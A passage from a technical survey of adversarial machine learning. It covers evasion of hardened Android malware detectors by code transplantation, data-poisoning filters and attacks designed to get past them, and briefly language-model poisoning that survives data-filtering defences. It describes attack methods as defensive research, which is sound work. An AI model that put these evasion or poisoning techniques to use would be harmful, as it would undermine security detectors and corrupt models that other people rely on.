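Researchers also tried to train classifiers to resist evasion. For a linear classifier, the simplest way is to change the penalty on the weights, which does not slow the finished detector. The theory came from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, whose robustness theorem for LASSO has a counterpart for support vector machines.

### Regularisation as protection against a disturbance

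Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, imagine an opponent who moves the training examples before the SVM sees them. The opponent can divide the movement among the examples in any way, but the sizes of all the moves must add up to at most c. For given weights, the largest total hinge loss that the opponent can cause is

c × ‖w‖ + (sum of the hinge losses on the original examples)

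Minimising this worst case is therefore the same as training an SVM with a penalty on ‖w‖. The standard SVM penalises ½‖w‖² instead, but with a suitable constant it gives the same classifiers.

Moving an example by a distance s lowers its score by at most s × ‖w‖, so an opponent with a total budget of c can raise the total loss by at most c × ‖w‖. The opponent reaches this maximum by spending the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong. Suppose there is one feature with weight 2, c is 0.3, and a spam message scores −0.5, for a loss of 1.5. Moving it by 0.3 lowers the score to −1.1 and raises the loss to 2.1, a rise of 0.3 × 2. The same move applied to a spam message with a score of 3 would lower the score to 2.4, and the loss would still be zero.

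The theorem requires that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, so that there is always a misclassified example to move. If the data are separable, the formula gives only an upper limit on the damage. With the RBF kernel, the data are always separable in the kernel's feature space, so only the upper limit applies. The permitted moves must also be symmetric, so an attacker who can move an example in one direction must be able to move it equally far in the opposite direction. An attacker who can add keywords to a PDF but not remove them doesn't meet this condition.

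The penalty on the weights should match the limit on the attacker, by the same dual-norm rule that gives the largest drop in a linear score. The standard SVM suits an attacker who can move a sample only a limited straight-line distance. If the limit is on the total change, as for a spammer who wants to alter few words, the matching penalty is the largest absolute weight, which gives the infinity-norm SVM. The LASSO penalty suits an attacker who can change every feature, but each only slightly.

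The theorem is less informative about how much protection a detector gets. To apply it to evasion, Xu and colleagues treat future examples as disturbed copies of the training examples, so c must cover the total change to all of them. A spammer who alters five words in each of 1,000 messages makes a total change of 5,000. In an infinity-norm SVM that multiplies the sum of the losses by C, the matching c is 1/C. Setting C to 1 therefore protects against changes that add up to one word across the whole training set. An engineer who chooses C for accuracy alone may get very little security, even with the right kind of penalty.

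### Even weights and sparse weights

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested the matching rule on spam and malicious PDFs by comparing five SVMs that differed only in their penalties. The infinity-norm SVM penalises only the largest weight, so every other weight can grow to the same size without increasing the penalty. Strong regularisation therefore tends to make all the weights equal in absolute value. This forces an attacker to change many features, but the detector also has to extract and store all of them, which is a drawback on a phone or an embedded device.

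As a compromise, the group proposed the penalty

(1 − ρ) × (sum of absolute weights) + ρ × (largest absolute weight)

With two features, the pairs of weights that keep this penalty within a fixed limit form an octagon, so they called the result an octagonal SVM. A larger ρ favours security but produces fewer zero weights.

They measured how evenly a classifier spread its weights by dividing the sum of the absolute weights by the number of features times the largest absolute weight. Ten equal weights score 1, while two equal weights and eight zeros score 0.2. In each of five runs, they trained on 500 samples and attacked the malicious samples among another 500, with perfect knowledge of the classifier. The spam filter used 200 words. The PDF detector used 114 keyword counts, which the attacker could only increase.

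The infinity-norm SVM remained the most secure on both tasks as the number of changes grew, as the theorem predicts. The octagonal SVM was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights. On the PDFs, it was more secure than the standard SVM even though its weights were less even. Demontis and Russu's group explain that evenness is measured across all the weights, but an attacker who can only add keywords can exploit only the negative ones.

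Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, extended the approach to curved boundaries. Defences based on game theory and robust optimisation already existed, but Russu and colleagues say that they were not used in practice because they were complicated to implement, scaled poorly and had theoretical requirements that were hard to meet. They found that the choice of kernel is crucial. Adjusting the kernel's parameters and penalising one type of error more than the other also helped, because the boundary then enclosed the legitimate data more tightly. An attacker has to imitate legitimate files more closely to get past a closed boundary than to get past a linear classifier, which accepts everything on one side of a flat surface, including regions where no legitimate file has ever appeared.

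### The Drebin detector and a limit on every weight

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of hardened weights. Its title answers the question that Barreno and colleagues asked in 2006. The paper tested Drebin, a linear SVM detector from 2014 that is light enough to run on an Android phone.

Drebin uses static analysis, which means it examines an app without running it. It reads the app's compiled code and its manifest, a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. Each feature records whether a particular string is present, such as the permission to send text messages, a call to a sensitive system function, or a network address. The data produced more than a million features. Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 whose frequencies differed most between malware and benign apps.

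Since the largest absolute weight limits how far one change can lower the score, their hardened version, Sec-SVM, minimises the usual SVM objective with a lower and an upper bound on every weight:

w_lower ≤ wₖ ≤ w_upper, for every feature k

This has much the same effect as an infinity-norm penalty. The group preferred bounds because a designer can set tighter ones for features that are easier to change, but they used one pair of bounds for all features in their experiments.

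Training takes small steps downhill and pushes any weight that leaves its range back to the limit:

1. Start with random weights inside the bounds.
2. Pick a small random subset of the training apps and use it to estimate the gradient of the objective.
3. Move the weights against the gradient, with a step size that shrinks over time and that a line search adjusts.
4. Reset any weight outside its bounds to the nearest bound. With an upper bound of 0.5, a weight that has reached 0.56 goes back to 0.5.
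5. Update the constant b, which has no bounds.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the objective barely changes.

To choose the bounds, the group tried upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1. They kept the pair with the highest value of accuracy + 0.01 × security. Accuracy was the share of malware detected when 1% of benign apps raised a false alarm, and security was the same share averaged over attacks of increasing size. With a factor of 0.01, a gain of 50 percentage points in security adds only as much as a gain of half a point in accuracy.

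### Five levels of attack

Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs they trained on 30,000 apps, gave the attacker another 30,000 as substitute data, and tested on the rest. The attacks form a scale of increasing knowledge:

| Scenario | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero effort | Nothing about the detector | Sends the malware unchanged |
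| Obfuscation | Nothing about the detector | Disguises the code with DexGuard, a commercial tool for protecting apps against copying |
| Mimicry | The features, plus substitute apps | Adds features that are common in benign apps and removes those common in malware |
| Limited knowledge | Also the learning algorithm | Trains a copy and changes the features with the largest weights in the copy |
| Perfect knowledge | Also the trained weights | Changes the features with the largest weights in the real detector |

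In the last three scenarios, the attacker could either add features only or both add and remove them. The attacker could remove features only from the compiled code, because deleting a permission from the manifest would stop part of the malware from working.

Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the best alternative, which averaged 50 SVMs trained on random subsets of the data. That alternative caught over 96% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. Every detector still caught at least 90% when DexGuard encrypted most of the code, because the manifest remained readable.

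Under a perfect-knowledge attack, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level only after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, but the ratio is 7.5. The largest absolute weight averaged 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so a single change could lower the standard SVM's score five times as much as Sec-SVM's.

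Sec-SVM also had larger weights on features typical of malware than on those typical of benign apps. The best attack on it therefore mostly removed features, which is harder to do without breaking the app.

The group acknowledges leaving out malware that encrypts its whole code or downloads it later, because no static detector can read such code. They argue that these techniques leave their own traces, and call for a system that runs the app and monitors it. With enough changes, a mimicry attack gave malware almost the same features as benign apps, so no learning algorithm could have told them apart. The group describes detection as unsatisfactory under the two attacks in which the attacker knew the most, and recommends frequent retraining and varied training data to keep the attacker's knowledge out of date.

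The practical value of Sec-SVM depends on the assumption that an attacker who has to change many features will probably break the malware or leave visible traces. Sec-SVM's developers argued for this assumption but did not test it. They altered lists of features, not the apps themselves.

### Changing real apps

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues tested that assumption in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). The problem space contains the real objects, here Android apps, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers computed from them.

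Changing one feature of a real object often changes others, as Šrndić and Laskov had found with PDFs. A call to a system function needs valid parameters and supporting code, which may contain other strings that Drebin counts. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra strings side-effect features. They can raise or lower the score, and the attacker often cannot calculate them in advance.

The group also proved that an attack on real objects can exist only if an attack on the features exists under the corresponding limits. A proof that no permitted change of features evades a detector would therefore also rule out evasion by real apps. The reverse does not hold, because a list of features that evades the detector may not match any app the attacker can build.

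They set out four constraints for an attack in the problem space, and designed one that meets them all:

| Constraint | How the Android attack meets it |
|---|---|
| The attacker can actually make the changes | It only adds code, which it takes from benign apps |
| The malware still behaves as before | The added code sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs |
| The app looks plausible to a human inspector | The added code comes from real apps |
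| Automatic clean-up does not undo the changes | Analysis tools cannot easily tell that the condition is false, so they do not delete the code |

The attack works as follows:

1. Take the 500 features that count most strongly as benign. For each one, cut up to five pieces of code that contain it out of benign apps, along with everything the code depends on.
2. Insert each piece into a nearly empty app to find out which features it really adds. Discard pieces that look malicious overall.
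3. For a given malicious app, rank the pieces by how far each would lower the score. Skip any that would add more than one permission, or a permission that Android classes as dangerous.
4. Add pieces in that order until the calculated score is low enough, then transplant them all into the app and check the result.

The attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector. The data were about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, split at random so that changes in malware over time would not help the attacker. The group attacked both Drebin's SVM and Sec-SVM. One version of the attack stopped as soon as the app passed as benign, and another continued until the app's score was typical of a benign app.

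Every attack succeeded against both detectors, excluding apps that crashed the code-analysis software. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, over 50 on average, but most apps took less than 100 seconds to modify and none took more than about 33 minutes. The altered apps mostly stayed within the normal range of benign apps on measures such as size, and those that evaded Sec-SVM looked much like those that evaded the standard SVM.

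Hardening also seems to have reduced accuracy more here than in 2017. Before the attack, the standard SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, or 90%, and Sec-SVM detected 4,108, or 69%. The false-alarm rates may have differed, so the comparison is rough. Pierazzi and colleagues also set a tighter limit on the weights, 0.25.

### What remains of the 2017 claim

As Demontis and colleagues measured, Sec-SVM forces an attacker to change many more features, and this holds for real apps as well as for lists of numbers. But the attack refutes the expectation that so many changes would be impractical. One transplanted piece of code can add many features at once, so the number of features is a poor measure of the attacker's work. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the 2017 evaluation overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

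"More secure" is therefore best read as a claim about how much more effort evasion takes, which depends on the attacker's tools. Pierazzi and colleagues mention an earlier transplantation tool that tended to break apps after about ten modifications. It would probably have failed against Sec-SVM but often succeeded against the standard SVM. An attacker with the 2019 tool needs only a little more computing time per app to evade Sec-SVM than to evade the standard SVM. Writing such a tool takes a lot of work, but one group can write it and sell its use to many others, a threat that Pierazzi and colleagues call "adversarial-malware as a service".

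Newer results fit this reading. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on apps published between 2021 and 2024. The attacker can submit each app at most 20 times and sees only whether the detector flags it. The REPLICANT program practices on a substitute detector, learning by trial and error which pieces of benign code to add and when to submit the modified app. All the attacks drew on the same stock of code, so differences in their results come from how well they selected from it. The figures below are for a substitute of the same type as the target, trained on different apps.

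| Attack | Standard SVM evaded | Sec-SVM evaded |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces chosen at random | 74.2% | 54.3% |
| AdvDroidZero, a tree search | 73.5% | 53.6% |
| EvadeDroid, random pieces kept if they lower the score | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| The 2019 attack | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| REPLICANT | 99.1% | 98.2% |

Limiting the weights, as Sec-SVM does, stopped an additional fifth of the malware when the attacker chose changes at random, but almost no additional malware when the attacker chose them well. Even the random attack got more than half of the malware past Sec-SVM, so these limits offer little security on their own.

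### Training on attacks, and drift over time

McFadden and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the detector, adds the successful disguises to the training data, retrains, and repeats. After 15 rounds, they ran REPLICANT again with full access to the hardened detector. The table gives F1 scores for the first month after training, with no attack. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before adversarial training, it was 81.7 for the standard SVM and 78.7 for Sec-SVM.

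| Attack used in training | Standard SVM evaded | Sec-SVM evaded | Standard SVM, F1 | Sec-SVM, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 attack | 99.9% | 48.4% | 80.7 | 68.3 |
| REPLICANT | 9.8% | 8.9% | 73.7 | 60.8 |

Training on the 2019 attack did not protect the standard SVM even against that attack, which still evaded it every time. McFadden and colleagues explain that this attack always picks the pieces with the largest effect, so the defender sees few of the possible disguises. REPLICANT produces more varied disguises while it is learning. Training on these protected both SVMs far better but clearly reduced their accuracy. Sec-SVM was then barely more secure than the standard SVM and had a much lower F1 score.

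The protection did not extend to new code. When the defender trained with half of the stock of code and the attacker used the same half, REPLICANT evaded the seven detectors 8.7% of the time on average. This rose to 91.3% when the attacker had the whole stock. Real attackers can collect new code from any benign app, so a defender would have to keep retraining.

Detectors also lose accuracy without attacks of this kind. *DRMD* (2025) attributes this to developers adding new functions to benign apps and to malware increasingly imitating those apps. Manual checking cannot keep up. The paper cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps are submitted to Google's store each day and that an average company can review 80 a day by hand.

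In McFadden and colleagues' tests, the standard SVM's F1 score was 81.7 in the first month but averaged 25.8 over three years, and Sec-SVM's averaged 24.7. These losses are as serious as those from many deliberate attacks, and limits on the weights did nothing to prevent them. Researchers have since built larger collections of apps to study the problem. *LAMDA* (2025) contains over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, described by Drebin's features. *McNdroid* (2026), which spans 12 years, reports that long-term changes in malware also hamper methods meant to adapt to them.

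A common remedy is to label a small number of new apps each month, chosen because the detector's predictions for them are uncertain, and retrain the detector. McFadden and colleagues used 400 apps a month, which would take about five days to label at 80 a day. The results below are averages over all seven detectors and three years. The attacker had learned to evade the original detector and did not adapt to later versions.

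| Upkeep of the detector | F1 over three years | Malware that evades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly retraining on new apps | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training once, at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then monthly retraining on new apps | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| The same, with new disguised malware added each month | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary retraining gradually undid the protection, but adding new disguises each month preserved it. The evasion rates were very low because the attacker did not adapt to the detectors. In the earlier test, an attacker who adapted to the hardened detectors evaded them 9.9% of the time on average, even without new code.

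Evaluations now often cover both problems. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition, held at a machine learning security conference that year, which tested Android malware detectors against changes to features, changes to real apps, and drift.

### Detectors that ignore added code

The 2019 attack and REPLICANT only add code, so a monotone detector, whose score never falls when features are added, would stop them completely. A linear classifier is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Sec-SVM would meet this condition with a lower bound of 0 on its weights, but Demontis and colleagues tried no lower bound above −0.1.

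The drawback is that signs of a benign app can no longer count in its favour. Pierazzi and colleagues noted that an earlier monotone detector for Windows malware raised many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced this drawback with a detector called MalSets. A linear classifier adds up the evidence from all features, so benign features can cancel malicious ones. MalSets converts each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position. A new feature can raise these values but never lower them, and the final stage is built so that higher values never reduce the malware score. Because a general text model does the conversion, MalSets can also use strings absent from its training data. In their Android collection, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not appeared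 in the training year.

None of the five kinds of attack tested evaded MalSets, including attacks with full knowledge of it, and its accuracy matched that of the best detectors without this protection. The design guarantees that attackers can't evade detection by only adding features. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or obfuscate features, and heavy obfuscation was similarly outside the scope of the 2017 study. Pierazzi and colleagues had also suggested that attackers could get around monotone detectors by starting from a benign app and adding as little malicious code as possible.

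## Filtering suspicious training data, 2017 to 2018

Hardened weights defend against evasion. The simplest defence against poisoning is data sanitisation, which means discarding training examples that look wrong before training begins. A poisoned example that looked just like the clean data would hardly change the model, so removing unusual examples should remove most of the harm. People cannot check thousands of emails or files by hand, so the filter has to be a statistical rule.

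### How the filters work

Each filter gives every training example a score for how unusual it is, then discards the highest-scoring ones, for example the top 5% of each class. The main filters differ in what they measure:

- **Distance from the class centre.** The filter averages the examples in each class and discards those far from their own average. The examples it keeps lie inside a sphere.
- **Distance along the line between the centres.** This filter ignores every direction except the one that runs from one class centre to the other. The examples it keeps lie inside a slab.
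- **Neighbours.** The filter discards an example if even its nearest neighbours, say the closest five, are far away. A variant looks at labels instead, and discards an example if most of its neighbours belong to the other class.
- **Loss.** The defender trains a model on all the data and discards the examples that it fits worst.

In the one-feature SVM from the discussion of the 2012 attack, the clean examples lay at 1 and −1, and the attacker reversed the classifier with one negative example at 25. The first three filters would easily catch that example because it lies far from everything else, but the loss filter would remove it last. The poisoned SVM has a weight of −0.04, so it gives the attacker's example a score of −1 and a hinge loss of 0, while every clean example has a loss of 1.04.

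### TRIM, a filter for regression

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues tried to avoid this trap by alternating between training and filtering. They studied linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. They first strengthened the 2015 attack on LASSO and ridge regression by letting the attacker optimise each added example's target value as well as its features. In one test, a LASSO model predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin. When poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients.

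Their defence, TRIM, needs an estimate of n, the number of clean examples among the N in the training set. It works as follows:

1. Pick n examples at random and fit a model to them.
2. Compute that model's error on all N examples.
3. Keep the n examples with the smallest errors and fit a new model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept examples stops falling.

Suppose a model predicts the same number for everyone, the clean values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the attacker adds 10. If TRIM starts with 1, 2, 3 and 10, its first prediction is their average, 4. The four values closest to 4 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so TRIM drops the 10 and predicts 2.5. Those four values are still the closest, so it stops.

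The procedure always ends, and in the experiments it took at most a few dozen rounds. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) points out that it could take exponentially long in the worst case, and proposes a faster alternative and a stronger attack.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a guarantee, which follows from a short argument. Let n be the number of clean examples and αn the number of poisoned ones. Consider the n examples and the model that together give the lowest loss. This loss cannot exceed that of the model trained on the clean data, because the n clean examples are one possible choice. At least (1 − α)n of the chosen examples are clean, since the attacker added only αn. The average squared error on those clean examples is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss without poisoning, or 1.25 times for α = 0.2.

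This guarantee holds whatever the attacker adds, but only if TRIM finds the best choice of examples to keep, which it may not. The guarantee also leaves out up to αn clean examples, which the model may fit very badly. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on most of the clean data should be close to the error on all of it. That would be reasonable if the missing examples were a random sample, but the attack influences which ones TRIM drops.

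In tests on medical, loan and house-price data, TRIM kept the error of ridge regression and LASSO within 1% of its level without poisoning. Older methods from robust statistics did much worse. On the house-price data, the error of one such method, Huber regression, was more than three times that of an undefended model. However, Jagielski and colleagues designed all the attacks in these tests to damage undefended models, so the results do not show how well TRIM would work against an attacker who expected it.

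### Bounding the damage that gets past a filter

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated a limit on the damage that any attack could do to an SVM protected by both the sphere and slab filters, rather than only testing particular attacks.

Let ε be the number of poisoned examples as a share of the clean ones. The calculation begins with the loss on new data:

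loss on new data ≈ average loss on the clean training data

≤ average loss on the clean training data + ε × average loss on the poison

The second line holds because losses are never negative. Training chooses the model that makes this last sum as small as possible, so the sum cannot be larger than it would be for any other model θ. The attacker can do no worse to θ than put all the poison where its loss is highest. For every θ, the loss is therefore at most

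(average clean loss of θ) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example that the filter accepts)

Each choice of θ gives a valid limit, and a computer can search for the θ that gives the lowest one. Suppose that some θ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and that ε is 3%. If the filter rejects every example on which θ has a loss above 1.5, the limit is 0.03 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.075. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most 7.5%. If the filter accepts examples with losses up to 10, the limit rises to 0.33, which guarantees only that the error rate is at most 33%.

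The search for θ also produces an attack. At each step, the computer finds the accepted example with the highest loss under the current θ, then adjusts θ to reduce the limit. The examples it collects can be used as poison. On image data, the training loss under this attack almost reached the calculated limit, so the limit was close to the true worst case for that loss.

The result is a bound only under certain assumptions. The "≈" requires enough data and regularisation for the loss on the clean training examples to be close to the loss on new ones. The calculation also assumes that the clean examples the filter removes would not have changed the model much. In its simplest form, it assumes a filter that uses the true class centres, which the poison cannot influence. No real defender knows these centres, but if even this ideal filter fails, a practical one is unlikely to succeed. Because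 the calculation needs clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage, not to guarantee the performance of a deployed system.

### Data sets that resist and data sets that do not

Steinhardt and colleagues found large differences between data sets. They tested two sets of images: handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, and Dogfish, which contains photographs of dogs and fish described by 2,048 features from a neural network. Without poison, the error was about 1% on both. The table shows the results when the attacker added 30% poison.

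| Data set | Calculated limit on the error, true centres | Highest error in the tests, true centres | Error when the filter estimated the centres from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1s and 7s | 7% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 10% | at most 4% | 22% |

Film reviews from the website IMDB were much easier to attack. The classifier labels reviews as positive or negative, and only 3% poison raised its error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. The reviews have 89,527 word features, most of which say little about whether the writer liked the film. These irrelevant words increase the distance between a typical review and its class centre without moving the two classes further apart, so a filter loose enough to keep typical reviews also lets through harmful poison.

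The last column of the table shows the danger of fitting a filter to data the attacker has already changed. The attacker put most of the poison in one place, which moved the estimated centre of a class and rotated the line between the two centres. The slab rotated with it and then accepted poison from well outside the original region.

The amount of poison matters a great deal. If the two classes are equally large and all the poison is in one, 3% poison makes up about 6% of that class and moves its centre about 6% of the way towards the poison. With 30% poison, the centre moves 37.5% of the way. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image data sets against up to 5% poison when the filter estimated the class centres from the poisoned data.

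### Poison designed to pass the filters

The next year the same three researchers attacked a wider range of filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They tested the four types described above, using distance for the neighbour filter, and a fifth that finds the main directions of variation in the data and discards examples far from them. Each filter removed 5% of each class. The attacker could add at most 3% poison and did not know which filter the defender would use, so an attack counted as successful only if it worked against all five.

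Their first idea was to put the poisoned examples close together. A filter that removes isolated examples will miss a tight group. Six identical examples, for instance, each have five neighbours at distance zero, however far they are from the rest of the data. A filter that compares neighbours' labels would also miss the group, because its members all have the same label. Clustering also helps against the loss filter. Fitting a hundred copies of a strange example reduces the total training loss much more than fitting just one, so the model is more likely to fit them, and the loss on each copy is then low.

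Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not weaken the attack against an SVM. Any model that an attacker can produce with many different examples, they can also produce with copies of two, one per class. With the hinge loss, each example that violates the margin pulls the weights in proportion to its feature values, so several such examples in one class have the same total pull as that many copies of their average. The average also passes the filter if the region the filter accepts is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points, as spheres and slabs do. The attacker can add a little random noise to each copy to keep a defender from removing them by deleting exact duplicates.

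Clustering poisoned examples does not get them past the sphere and slab filters, because a small amount of poison barely moves the class centres these filters use. Koh and colleagues therefore added the filters to the optimisation as constraints, so that they searched only among examples that would pass. Word counts must be whole numbers, so they also had to ensure that rounding would not push an example back outside the sphere.

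The loss filter was harder to include, because it depends on the model, which depends on the poison. Two of their three attacks get around this by choosing the bad model first:

1. Add copies of some test examples with reversed labels to the clean data, and train a model on the result. This "decoy" model makes many errors on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well.
2. Search for poison that passes the sphere and slab filters, has a low loss under the decoy, and pulls training towards the decoy.
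3. Repeat with other decoys and keep the most damaging result.

If training ends up near the decoy, the poison has a low loss and the loss filter keeps it.

The table gives results for spam detection on the Enron emails, where the error without poison was 3%. The errors are for whichever of the five filters protected the SVM best.

| Attack | How it finds the poison | Error with 3% poison | Time to reach 17% error |
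|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Follows the gradient, as in the 2012 attack, but stays within the constraints | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | Solves for two examples that would make the decoy the result of training | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | Keeps adding the example that the current model fits worst, among those the decoy fits well | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

On the IMDB reviews, the min-max attack raised the error from 12% to 29%.

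Stronger regularisation, which Barreno and colleagues had suggested as a defence in 2006, generally made poisoning more damaging when the defender used the sphere filter. A heavily regularised SVM is less able to fit the poison and the clean data at the same time, so it fits the clean data less well. Stronger regularisation did sometimes help the loss filter catch more poison.

These attackers had considerable advantages. They knew the clean training data, the defender's settings and even the test set, from which they built the decoys. As in the 2012 attack, they also chose the labels and did not have to build real objects. A person might therefore have noticed that the poisoned emails were unreadable. When the defender trained with a different loss function or stopped training early, the loss filter significantly reduced the damage, but the other filters did not.

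### Why the bound and the attacks are compatible

The 2018 attacks were consistent with the 2017 bound. They succeeded on the Enron and IMDB data, which the bound had not shown to be safe, and the 2017 attack had already done serious damage on IMDB. On the MNIST digits, where the bound was low, 3% poison had no appreciable effect in 2018 either, but on Dogfish it raised the error from 1% to 8%.

The bound also covers only the sphere and slab filters, not the filters based on neighbours or loss, which clustering the poison defeats. Those filters score each example against the other training data, including the rest of the poison. The sphere and slab filters use the data only to estimate two centres, which are hard to move with 3% poison. Koh and colleagues confirmed this on the Enron emails, where accounting for how the poison would shift the filter increased the error by only a few percentage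 points.

With 30% poison, the shift matters much more. On the MNIST digits, the influence attack raised the error by 1.1 points without exploiting the shift and by 7.5 points when exploiting it. The specialised 2017 attack raised it by 39 points. A bound for a fixed filter is therefore a poor guide to how the same filter performs when fitted to heavily poisoned data.

The two papers also set the filters differently, so better attacks may not explain all of the difference between 23% and 29% on IMDB. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues illustrated the sphere and slab filters with thresholds that removed 30% of the clean data, whereas the 2018 filters removed only 5% of each class.

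### Testing a defence against attackers who know about it

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The 2018 experiments show how much testing with such an attack can change the assessment of a defence. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could get past the filters. The 2017 min-max attack, even with better handling of word counts, reached only 10% error on the Enron emails against the loss filter. A defender who stopped testing there would have concluded the filter worked fairly well. Adding the decoys, which were designed to account for the loss filter, more than doubled the error.

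A failed attack is weak evidence of security unless the attacker was trying to beat that particular defence. Koh and colleagues recommend testing each defence against attacks designed to beat it, and regard a proof under a clear threat model as the best evidence of security. They also doubt that more sophisticated filters will solve the problem, because for many kinds of data an attacker could skew the averages with plausible-looking examples even if the filter had a perfect model of clean data.

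*Novel Defenses Against Data Poisoning in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Weerasinghe, 2019) gives suspicious examples less weight instead of discarding them, based on how the data are spread around each one. The method still depends on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones.

Several newer filters have performed well against fixed attacks. *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025) combines filtering with adversarial training in a defence called SecureLearn. The three test attacks changed labels at random, targeted one part of the data, or exploited outliers. Recall, the share of each class correctly identified, stayed at or above 97% for neural networks but fell to 57% for one simpler classifier. None of the three attacks was designed specifically against SecureLearn.

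*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter for training recordings of spoken commands, some of which an attacker has poisoned to plant a backdoor triggered by a sound such as a clap or a whistle. In most cases the filter removed over 98% of the poison and at most 8% of the clean data. The tests varied the trigger sound, its length and its position, but these variations do not show how well the filter works against an attacker who tries to make poisoned recordings cluster with clean ones. Even a high removal rate may not be enough, because a few dozen poisoned recordings can make the backdoor work, and in one setting 54 remained after the filter removed 99% of the poison.

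A filter can also use data that the attacker has not touched. *SAGE* (2026) cleans a training set by comparing its examples with a small number that people have already verified. The poison then cannot change what the filter treats as normal, but the defence depends on the verified examples. Koh and colleagues had noted that an attacker who gets poison into the trusted set can defeat such a filter, and that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that data instead.

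*TraceGuard* (2026) argues that when a filter relies on a visible difference between clean and poisoned examples, attackers can adapt by adding a constraint that hides the difference, as Koh and colleagues did. It therefore recommends that filters look for properties that the poison cannot lose without becoming much less effective. This is a better design principle than looking for whatever separates today's poison from clean data, but only attacks that try to hide a given property can show whether it is that hard to hide.

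The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically normal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of language models, and the poison survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, including one that paraphrased every example. Filtering failed even when the defender knew exactly how the poison had been inserted, so they recommend also inspecting the trained model.

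## Learning methods with proved tolerance of poisoned data, from 2019

The 1993 theorem that Barreno and colleagues cited limits even the kind of proof that Koh and colleagues trusted most. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li showed that if an attacker controls a share β of the training examples, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below β/(1 − β) on every kind of data. This limit is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, so with one poisoned example for every 100 clean ones, the limit is 1%.

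### Two rules that the data cannot tell apart

The proof describes two situations that call for different answers but produce the same training data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a simple version, which works as follows for a spam filter:

1. Suppose that only two messages exist. Message A makes up 99% of the mail and is legitimate. Message B makes up the other 1%.
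2. Under one possible rule B is spam, and under another it is legitimate. The filter has to learn which rule is true.
3. For every 100 clean emails, the attacker adds one copy of B with the wrong label.
4. The training set then contains 99 copies of A, one copy of B marked as spam and one copy of B marked as legitimate, whichever rule is true.

Whichever label the filter gives B, under one of the two rules it will be wrong about every copy of B, which is 1% of the mail. More data would not help, because the two labels would still appear equally often. In general, the attack works when B makes up a share ε of the clean mail and (1 − β)ε = β, so ε = β/(1 − β). An attacker who controls more examples than the attack needs can make some of them clean.

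The argument assumes that the filter always gives the same answer for B. Kearns and Li say their results also cover classifiers that answer at random, but that does not seem to hold for this theorem. A filter that tosses a coin for B is wrong half the time under either rule, so its error is only 0.5%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) credits Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues with proving in 1999 that random answers can at best halve the error floor. It also gives the first method that achieves this halving with a reasonable amount of data. The method must repeatedly find the rule that makes the fewest training errors, which is intractable for linear classifiers in general. Blanc also shows that a classifier can do about as well without random answers, provided that no single input like B makes up much of the data.

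The floor is higher when the attacker can choose which clean examples to overwrite. If B makes up 2β of the mail, the attacker can relabel half of its copies, so that B again appears equally often with each label in the training data. The floor is then 2β for ordinary classifiers. Blanc proved that it is 1.5β for classifiers that may answer at random.

### Comparing the floor with the attacks

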